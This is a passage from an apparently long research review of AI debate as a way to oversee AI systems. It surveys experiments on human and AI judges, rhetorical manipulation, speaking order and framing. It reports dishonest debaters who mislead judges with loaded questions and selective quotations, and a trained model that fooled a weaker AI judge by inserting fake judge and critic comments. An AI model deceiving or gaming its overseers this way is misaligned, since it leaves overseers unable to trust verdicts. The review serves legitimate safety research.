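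Agreement was better in Romanian, at 0.84 and 0.68. Ștefan and Nisioi had removed questions with several parts and tested their annotators on difficult cases first, and over half of the Romanian answers were explicit, so we can't say which of these made the difference. Agreement on individual labels varied a great deal:

| Label in the Romanian data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Clarification | 1.00 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.88 |
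| Explicit | 0.86 |
| General | 0.46 |
| Deflection | 0.36 |

People readily agree when a speaker has answered directly or admitted not knowing. They agree much less about whether a speaker has shifted from the question to a related one, which is what a debate judge has to decide. These annotators had training, written definitions and more than a minute per answer on average, and no debaters were trying to confuse them.

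Automatic systems have trouble in the same area. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a best score of 0.89 and a median of 0.72 among 41 entries for the three broad classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each class equally. With all nine labels, the best language models that Ștefan and Nisioi tested scored 0.63 in English and 0.68 in Romanian. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) found that its system mainly confused ambivalent answers with clear ones, as the human annotators had. Better models may well close this gap, but even a perfect score would only mean that a system matched the human labels, which don't include premise rejection.

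### Two errors with unequal evidence

These findings suggest that a judge could miss smooth dodges and punish candid refusals to answer. The evidence that people miss smooth dodges is good. Rogers and Norton found a large effect four times, and it shrank when they directed attention to the question. The main doubt is how much of the effect remains when the judge can reread the debate.

Good evidence also shows that people distrust an unexplained refusal to answer a fair question. One might infer that judges also punish a debater who justifiably rejects a premise, but this assumes that a lay judge who can't verify the reason will react much as if there were none. The voters in Clementson's study mostly ignored a truthful rebuttal, which gives the inference some support. However, a specific reason gives the judge something to check, and an opponent who has invented two leaks may be unable to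 say where they are.

A judge can be fairly tolerant of premise rejection and still favour the wrong debater, because smooth dodges draw such a small penalty. In Rogers and Norton's second experiment, the penalty was 0.18 points for a smooth dodge and 0.71 for an obvious one. A judge who mistook a premise rejection for an obvious dodge would therefore penalize it about four times as heavily as a smooth dodge. To penalize honest rejections less than smooth dodges, a judge would have to deduct less than 0.18 points for them, which is practically nothing.

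Rogers and Norton's method could test whether audiences punish the right speakers if the script were changed. The questioner would ask a question with a false premise that participants couldn't check from their own knowledge, such as which of two data leaks was worse when at least one never happened. The speaker would accept the premise, change the subject smoothly, decline to answer without giving a reason, or reject the premise and explain why. Other participants would hear the same four replies in a case where both leaks were real, so the speaker who rejected the premise would be lying. Without this second case, participants who believed every denial would appear to judge speakers well.

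## Does debate help human judges find the truth, and did the experiments allow fights over framing?

In six experiments published between 2022 and 2026, people judged debates about questions with known answers. Short written arguments didn't help the judges in 2022. In the four later experiments, judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. But the researchers always fixed the question and its two possible answers in advance, which left debaters little to gain by reframing it. They also didn't report how judges treated debaters who rejected a question's premise.

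### Short arguments that didn't help

Both 2022 experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with hard multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) narrowed each question to the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Paid writers who had read the story each argued for one answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations as support. The judges were 194 online workers who could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds. They did better with the quotations than without them, but adding the arguments didn't help further.

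Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing argument, so nobody had pointed out its flaws. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Michael and colleagues later suggested that these judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they could skim the story themselves.

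### Stories the judge couldn't read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the same reading test but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so nobody could fake one. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then either continue or end the debate and state how likely each answer was to be correct.

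Judges favoured the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the gap disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and its dishonest consultants were much less convincing than human ones.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn it wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the software used the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

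Khan and colleagues also measured which side gained more as the arguments became more persuasive, this time with an AI model as judge. The side with the correct answer gained more in debates, but consultants defending the wrong answer gained more in consultancies. In the earlier bell-curve example, a dishonest debater wins by having more frames to choose from. In these debates, the extra appeal of arguments that fitted the facts seems to have outweighed any such advantage, although picking the best of a few candidates is a modest search compared with training.

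The result also depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story, and the judge couldn't tell.

### Judges who started with the wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 because people have strong opinions about it, which judges rarely have about an unfamiliar story. Half of their 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease, and half were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether claims from a fact-checked collection were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, and the judge could question either debater.

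Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Much of the gap arose because judges kept correct answers more often in debates. Judges who accepted the consensus and started with the right answer abandoned it in 36% of consultancies, compared with 13% of debates. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

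In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment with 507 participants, each of whom judged a single case. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that fitted those beliefs. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false general belief was that none had ever existed. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it had focused on exploratory research.

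In each condition, about half the participants started with the true general belief and half with the false one, so the researchers could compare how often a debate corrected a mistake with how often it caused one. Participants first chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Some of these participants answered a question about a related statement instead of the original one, and others then discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models. A separate group questioned a single consultant.

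| Condition or voting method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. For the votes, the researchers combined answers that participants had already given individually. Giving confident judges more weight makes sense because participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. Discussion between people didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% just before it to 62.2% after.

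The 16-point rise for individual judges probably overstates how much debate helped. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may just be a return to chance after an unlucky start. The percentages fit 53 of 92 judges ending up right, which guessing could easily produce. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be luck in groups of this size, but the three earlier experiments found gaps of about ten points, which makes luck less likely.

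AI judges benefited less consistently. Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models, all weaker than the debaters on standard tests. When the models weren't told to hold a particular belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When told to hold the false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Voting among copies of this model brought no significant gain, and making them reach a consensus lowered their accuracy.

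This doesn't prove that AI models are generally worse at weighing arguments. They probably knew many of the answers already, which left debate little to add. They were also told both to hold a false belief and to revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons, and a model may struggle to follow both instructions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged the debates about as accurately as people did (69.8%), and reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human profile to imitate.

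### How much was left to fight over

The experiments differed in how far anyone could dispute or explore the question.

| Experiment | Source of the question and answers | Could the judge answer "neither"? | Could the judge ask questions? | What the researchers recorded about replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Reading test | No | No | Nothing, as nobody replied |
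| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Reading test | Could abstain | No | Whether rebuttals addressed the argument |
| Michael and colleagues | Reading test | Could give even odds | Yes | Ratings of how well debaters responded |
| Khan and colleagues | Reading test | Could give even odds | In one of two versions | Main causes of wrong verdicts |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fact-checked claims | No | Yes | Types of persuasion |
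| Carro and colleagues | The researchers | No | Only in consultancy | Judges' answers and confidence |

Fixing the answers limits framing control because the judge always sees both, in words that neither debater chose. Michael and colleagues also told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked correct, which gave everyone the same standard for settling ambiguities. They note that a real user's question comes with no such standard. Debaters could then persuade the user to commit to a framing that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

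After some pilot debates, Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, for the same reason as the OpenAI team. They report no comparison with debates where one side went first, so we still don't know how much the rule helps.

Carro and colleagues gave debaters even less freedom over framing. They required each debater to argue from the general belief behind its statement, because otherwise debaters might exploit ambiguous words until the two positions were hardly different. A debater defending the "exploratory research" statement had to argue as though supersonic aircraft had never existed, and couldn't try a more effective frame.

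This rule may have helped the honest debater. The dishonest case rested openly on a false belief, and the honest debater's assigned argument contradicted it. A participant whose view became more accurate had therefore accepted something like a premise rejection. But the false belief wasn't hidden inside a question, so the honest debater could attack it without seeming evasive.

In the two-turn experiment, judges could abstain, but writers of wrong answers earned the same bonus for an abstention as for a win, so they could profit by making a good question look confusing. In most of the other experiments, a judge who thought both answers were wrong still had to choose one.

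One of Michael and colleagues' debates shows what can happen when neither answer is correct. In the story, a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor represent medicine and surgery. The question asked for their specialties, but the answer choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The debater assigned "Blood, Brain" began by saying that neither answer was correct, and quoted the passage that gives the real specialties. The opponent falsely claimed that the doctors had no specialties, and accused the first debater of self-contradiction and of grasping at straws.

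The judge admitted to being "deeply confused", but reasoned that if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, the vote could go to "Unknown" by default. The truthful correction had given the judge a reason to vote against the person who made it. "Unknown" was the reading test's correct answer, so the debate counts as a success for the judge, and this kind of evasion penalty doesn't show up in accuracy figures. The researchers picked this transcript because it was unusual, so it isn't evidence of how often judges react this way.

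### Why judges chose wrongly

Michael and colleagues read every debate that a judge got wrong and tagged the causes, sometimes more than one per debate. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 24 debates. This table lists the causes most relevant to framing and evasion, along with the two most common causes.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Number of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
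| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | 4 |
| Question had a false presupposition, or the answer was plainly wrong | 13% | 3 |

Playing to a false intuition is the closest of these to framing control, but it would also cover a simple appeal to what sounds likely. The five debates in which the honest side failed to respond may include some evasion penalties, but the researchers classed all five as mistakes by the debater and had no tag for a judge who penalized a justified refusal. They also tagged only the wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often honest debaters left a point unanswered and won anyway, and we can't use the 21% to estimate how much an unanswered point lowers a debater's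 chance of winning.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts in which judges reached the wrong verdict. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. In consultancies, judges most often erred because they failed to get key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Both analyses suggest that missing evidence misled judges more often than clever framing did, at least with these debaters.

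Misleading emphasis appears in the published transcripts. In one story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. A consultant had to argue for the wrong answer, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant kept returning to a genuine quotation from Pashkov, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but not that Pashkov had planted their invoice in a stolen car. The judge chose the wrong answer. In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge ended up 99% confident that Pashkov wanted scapegoats.

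In another consultancy, the consultant argued that people in the story became "changelings", with bodies altered for life on other planets, mainly to gain superhuman powers. When the judge asked for the full text that followed one of the consultant's quotations, the consultant supplied words from before and after the phrase "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" but left out the phrase itself. Each quotation carried numbers showing its place in the story, so the gap was visible. The judge insisted on the missing words, chose the right answer and complained of the consultant's "dodginess". The evasion penalty worked as it should here because the judge could see exactly what the consultant had withheld.

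Judges didn't always penalize a debater for dodging a point. In one debate, the judge remarked that the dishonest debater had never answered an important point. The dishonest debater then exposed a lie told by the honest one, which was a worse setback for the honest side, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the dishonest debater's answer.

Michael and colleagues also held feedback sessions, which produced advice mainly about consultancies. The advice was for debaters to address questions "even if they aren't important", and for judges not to believe a debater just for engaging with them. The advice to debaters suggests that leaving a question unanswered seemed risky. It's sensible when a question is merely irrelevant, but an honest debater who followed it when asked a loaded question might accept the premise to seem cooperative.

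Rahman and colleagues had two AI models identify the types of persuasion in their transcripts. Both models found debaters citing conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, while emotional appeals were rare. The reported categories don't include refusing a question or changing its terms, so the analysis can't show whether either tactic affected verdicts.

### What an average can hide

Accuracy of 84% or 88% is good evidence that an opponent helps the judge when debaters use whatever tactics occur to them. It is much weaker evidence about the best tactic a dishonest debater could find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right in 88% of ordinary debates but in only 20% of those where the dishonest debater asks a well-chosen loaded question. If debaters happen to do this in 5% of debates, the average accuracy is

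0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 20% = 84.6%.

Michael and colleagues measured almost exactly that. In 154 debates, a debater would ask the loaded question about eight times and win about six of those debates. Someone reading the wrong verdicts might not recognise six differently worded questions as the same tactic. A debater trained to win could learn to use the tactic every time, and accuracy would then drop to 20%.

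If the tactic never came up in 154 debates, we could be 95% confident that debaters like these use it in less than about 2% of debates. We still wouldn't know how often debaters who use it win.

The dishonest debaters in these experiments probably didn't argue as well as they could have. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. In one randomly chosen transcript, the debater with the wrong answer asks for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy. Khan and colleagues used models whose training had inclined them to be honest, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Carro and colleagues describe their results as average-case, because their debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for claims the judge would get wrong. The researchers didn't train debaters against the human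 judges in any of the six experiments, whereas a developer using debate for training would train them against an AI judge.

It's also uncertain whether the truth keeps its advantage as persuaders improve. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to change people's answers in one-on-one conversations. When people weren't confident, the models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, and judges who need a debate usually aren't confident. The truth also had a smaller advantage when AI models did the persuading than when people did, possibly because the models were more persuasive overall.

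Those conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that greater persuasiveness favoured the wrong answer in consultancy, but the right one in debate. The most likely reason is that an opponent can correct a false claim, but the correction doesn't protect a judge who mistakes it for a dodge.

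## Can a debater win through presentation or by speaking first?

To measure how much a particular rhetorical trick helps a debater, researchers have to let only one side use it and compare the verdicts, because overall accuracy can't show this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). They found that such tricks moved human judges towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Judges were also much more accurate when the side with the right answer spoke first, but this may only mean that some of the questions were harder than others.

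### Tricks on both sides of a mystery

The debates were about four short detective stories, which the judges hadn't read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the crime, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other side's, for six turns in all. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, couldn't ask questions, and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the right side.

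Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate per story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include one of four manipulations: anchoring, fallacies, jargon or verbosity. They did this for each side in turn and made two versions each time, which gave

4 stories × (1 plain + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates.

Testing a manipulation on both the correct and the incorrect side separates its influence from the effect of being correct. If only the debater accusing the innocent suspect had used jargon, and judges often chose that suspect, either the jargon or a misleading story could explain their choice.

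The analysis uses a signed predictor, X, which is +1 if the first speaker used a manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The model is

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + βX.

α measures any general preference for the first speaker, and β measures the effect of the manipulation. The debater who accused the culprit spoke first in two of the four stories, and both sides used manipulations equally often, so judges' skill at spotting culprits would not by itself produce a positive β.

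The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β. According to the model, judges chose the first speaker 69.3% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, and 52.0% of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6-point shift (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002) is half of that gap.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept measuring other evidence against one early reason | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
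| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts into legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 judges saw each one. The data also don't show that any manipulation worked better than another.

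### What the average includes

One assumption of the model is that manipulation helps both speakers equally, but the raw figures look less even. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time in plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used a manipulation and 50% when the second speaker did. Compared with plain debates, the second speaker gained 21 points from manipulation and the first speaker gained nothing. Only 72 judges saw a plain debate, so this difference could be chance, but the actual gain may not be 8.6 points for either speaker.

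Some of the shift may also be a response to evidence. The verbose debaters gave an additional reason with its own supporting facts, and a judge moved by more evidence isn't necessarily making a mistake. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect of the four.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or put the jargon into plain English. Debate relies on the opponent to do both. The experiment shows how far an unchallenged trick can move a judge who has heard both sides. A competent reply might shrink the effect but perhaps not eliminate it, because OpenAI's honest debaters found that explaining a verbal trick to the judge worked only some of the time.

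The researchers also showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. This removed tricks that had no effect on any model, so 8.6 points is probably more than an untested trick would gain, although training also selects for tricks that work.

The judges were easy to sway partly because they learned so little from the debates. The reported figures imply that they were right about 52% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates, barely better than guessing. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, were right 88% of the time. If a dishonest debater's manipulation shifted the log-odds there by the same 0.366, the honest debater would still win about 84% of verdicts.

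### Noticing the trick

After giving their verdict, judges said whether they had noticed bias and which side seemed more biased. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

The judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. They were asked about bias only after giving their verdict, though, so judges who had rejected a side also had a reason to call it biased.

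Noticing manipulation may help people resist it, but it didn't help judges pick the correct answer. Judges who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and those who didn't were right 51% of the time. The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down every debater with a suspicious style will reject many true answers, and an evasion penalty has the same weakness.

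Judges who said they were familiar with the manipulation in their debate followed it as often as other judges did. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. Giving confident judges more weight improved the verdicts in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, but it would not have helped here.

### How close this comes to framing control

Of the four manipulations, anchoring comes closest to setting the terms of the debate. The debater picks a reason early and then treats the dispute as being about whether the opponent's evidence outweighs it. In the researchers' courtroom example, the prosecutor starts with an inconsistency in the defendant's alibi and keeps returning to it, while granting that later evidence deserves consideration. A judge who goes along with this considers only whether the defence has explained the inconsistency, instead of who committed the crime.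 In the software debate, the dishonest debater could likewise begin with the log file and treat everything the honest debater says as an excuse for it.

Two of the seven fallacies also resemble framing control. A false dilemma restricts the answers a judge will consider. In one example, the only options are that a witness described an encounter exactly as it happened or made it all up, which leaves out an honest mistake. Begging the question puts the disputed conclusion into a description, as when a lawyer cites the defendant's "dishonest explanation" as proof of intent to mislead. The phrase "this change's two data leaks" does the same. But the experiment covered all seven fallacies in 16 debates, so it can't show the effect of either of these two alone.

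The experiment provides some evidence about framing control but none about evasion penalties. Every debate was about which of two suspects was guilty, and no debater took control of that question. The debaters also didn't ask each other loaded questions, so none had to choose between accepting a false premise and seeming to dodge. In addition, an AI model had graded every debate for quality beforehand, partly on whether each side's conduct was "non-evasive", and the researchers regenerated debates that scored too low overall.

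The judges' explanations give a better idea of how a successful frame might work, by changing which question judges try to answer. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence of who had been in the bedroom, 29 correctly chose Fiona. Of the 13 who based it on who had the opportunity to hide the necklace, only two chose her, and many of the others focused on the colonel's pockets.

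That is a difference of 70 points, far more than any manipulation produced. But the judges chose what to focus on, and they explained their reasoning only after the verdict. A judge who had already picked Fiona would naturally mention the heel marks. To measure the effect of the frame, researchers would have to assign it, for example by having one debater insist throughout that the case depends on who could have hidden the necklace.

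### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. These gaps are much bigger than the effect of the manipulations, and Liu and colleagues call them a substantial order effect.

They argue that balancing the speaking order let them estimate this effect cleanly, but they balanced it only across stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. A difference in difficulty between the two pairs would produce the same apparent effect even if order didn't matter.

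The table compares the four stories. Its third column covers only the judges who explained their verdicts. The last column gives the culprit's share of the two suspects' guilty votes on a mystery website, where people read the whole story.

| Story | Whom the first speaker accused | Judges who were right | Culprit's share of readers' guilty votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | The culprit | 72% | 84% |
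| *The Diamond Necklace* | The culprit | 66% | 53% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | The innocent suspect | 51% | 86% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | The innocent suspect | 29% | 58% |

Judges did best on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. If order made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in six. The researchers report a probability below one in a thousand, but their calculation treats the judges as independent and doesn't account for there being only four stories.

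The readers' votes still give some reason to believe in an order effect. Each pair contains one mystery that readers found easy and one they found hard, so their difficulty doesn't explain the gap. However, the debates used only a few clues from each story and may have been harder or easier to judge than the full text. The six AI models used for screening also read the four plain debates and chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so 71% of the time. Either people responded to the order, or they found different clues convincing than the models did.

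The researchers could easily have run a better test by showing the same speeches to other judges in the opposite order, since each debater wrote without seeing the opponent's exact words.

### Having the last word

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that the second speaker had an advantage. Four AI models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the sequential debates, one model spoke first in each of three rounds, and the other read that speech before replying. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pair's 290 debates.

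Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and a final speech that nobody can answer. Over three rounds, the second speaker can respond to three of the opponent's speeches, and the first speaker to only two. When both sides write at the same time, each can respond to two.

This result is also confounded, because the first speaker chose which position to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own view. For example, they described a vindictive judge for a question that set duty against retribution. The models often chose the position that this imaginary judge would like. The actual judge had no such personality and had been told to be objective. It also gave the same answer in about 86% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. As another AI model, the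 judge may well have shared the debaters' original moral views. If so, the second speaker often won because it was left with the position the judge already preferred. Alternating which model speaks first doesn't remove the problem, because whichever spoke first also chose the position.

The two experiments suggest opposite effects of speaking order, but neither isolates that effect, and they used different judges and different kinds of question. If both effects are real, the rules may explain the difference. In the detective debates, the second speaker spoke last but had no additional attack, because each side's rebuttal answered only the other's original accusation. The first speaker could therefore benefit from opening the debate without facing an extra attack.

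Unlike the last speaker, the first speaker describes the dispute to a judge who has heard nothing about it. In the detective debates, the opening was a factual account of the crime that emphasized the facts that best suited the speaker's side, which is a form of emphasis framing. If the dishonest debater opens the software debate by asking whether to gamble with customers' data, the honest debater has to argue within that description or use words to replace it.

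The last speaker can make an accusation that the opponent has no chance to answer. For example, "They never told you which leak is worse" would be a damaging final line, even if the honest debater had already explained that there are no leaks. So speaking first is probably more useful for controlling the frame, and speaking last for exploiting an evasion penalty. To test this, researchers would need to vary the speaking order while giving one debater a frame or a loaded question.

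### Who controls the topic in human debates

In debates between people, speakers can change the subject and try to keep the discussion on the new topic. During the first American presidential debate of 2016, the moderator announced the final question, but Hillary Clinton held the floor and listed insulting things Donald Trump had said about women. News outlets reported it as one of the debate's memorable moments. Rossiter's *Measuring Agenda Setting in Interactive Political Communication* uses this example to introduce a statistical model that finds topic changes in a transcript and estimates each speaker's tendency to make them. Moving to a new aspect of the same issue can count as a topic change, so the measure can capture some framing too.

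Rossiter found that people who set the agenda in face-to-face deliberations were more likely to shape the outcome. Common measures of participation didn't show this pattern. In online discussions, people who set the agenda were also more likely to get the result they wanted. These findings fit the idea that controlling the topic brings influence, but a persuasive person might be good at both setting the agenda and shaping the outcome without one causing the other.

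Studies of formal debates have mostly used Intelligence Squared, an American series in which panels of experts argue for and against a motion. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues analysed 118 of these debates in *Winning on the Merits* (2017). When winners changed the topic, they moved to one that was strong for their side 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers.

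These percentages are partly circular because the statistical model used to identify strong topics was trained on who won the same debates. As a check, three people rated the topics in 20 debates without knowing the results. They rated 44.4% of topics as strong for the winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers, although they often disagreed with one another. So winners probably did have better material, but the check doesn't show that changing the topic helped them win. A topic could also count as strong without leading to the truth.

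Changing the topic can also be a sign of weakness. *Staying on Topic* (Prabhakaran, Arora and Rambow, 2014) studied 20 debates among candidates for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Candidates with higher poll ratings tended to change the topic less, though the correlation was modest (−0.27). The correlation is with a candidate's standing before the debate, not with who won it. Leading candidates may have less need to change the subject.

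Another analysis of Intelligence Squared debates offers some evidence that a debater can respond within the opponent's frame and still win. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) examined words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Across 108 debates, the winners took up more of their opponents' words than the losers did. This could mean that the losers controlled the topic and lost anyway, but Zhang and colleagues favor the explanation that winners more actively challenged what their opponents said. In a debate about whether millennials stand a chance, for example, one side called them "digital natives", and the other replied that Generation X had founded the companies that made them so.

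Three people checked this explanation by reading a sample of 50 such words in context. They found that opponents had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven. In 13 cases, the two sides had used the same word for different ideas, so more than a quarter of the sample didn't measure what it was meant to.

Counting shared words also can't distinguish rejecting a premise from accepting it. In the software debate, "There are no leaks" and "The leak is minor" both repeat the opponent's word "leak."

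## Do AI judges make the same mistakes, and does training exploit them?

Training models by debate requires far more verdicts than people can supply. Kenton and colleagues note that an AI agent can produce millions of tokens (word fragments) in one attempt at a task, too much for people to judge quickly. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. AI judges accept wrong answers that look right, and models trained against them learn to write more of them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, adding an opponent largely prevented this, but only after they limited how much the opponent could write.

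### Training with and without an opponent

The model being trained was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it was judging.

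In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a critic's attack on the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. That run gives a rough upper limit on how accurate the training could have made the model.

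They scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they have no relation to it. A judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones. If 73% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 73% accurate.

In the baseline, the judge's score fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the run that rewarded correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

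(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

Staying near peak accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment. The two points are also less certain, because they come from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the team acknowledges that its statistics overstate confidence by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

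The baseline model won undeserved votes partly by sounding authoritative and by inserting fake comments from the judge or an imaginary critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although the judge hadn't changed.

In one of the published transcripts, the solver's wrong answer depends on how the solver set up the problem. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first after lunch. Under that assumption, the orders differ only in which of letters 1 to 7 remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities.

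But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fall in any of k + 1 positions among them or already be typed, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The judge checked the arithmetic that followed from the solver's assumption, found no errors and accepted 128.

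This mistake resembles neorich's argument about the iceberg, in which every step was right once the reader had agreed on what to count. Framing can affect even a mathematics problem if the solver has to turn a story into a calculation. A critic could have exposed the error by asking why letter 9 couldn't be finished already, but the baseline had no critic.

### What the critics learned

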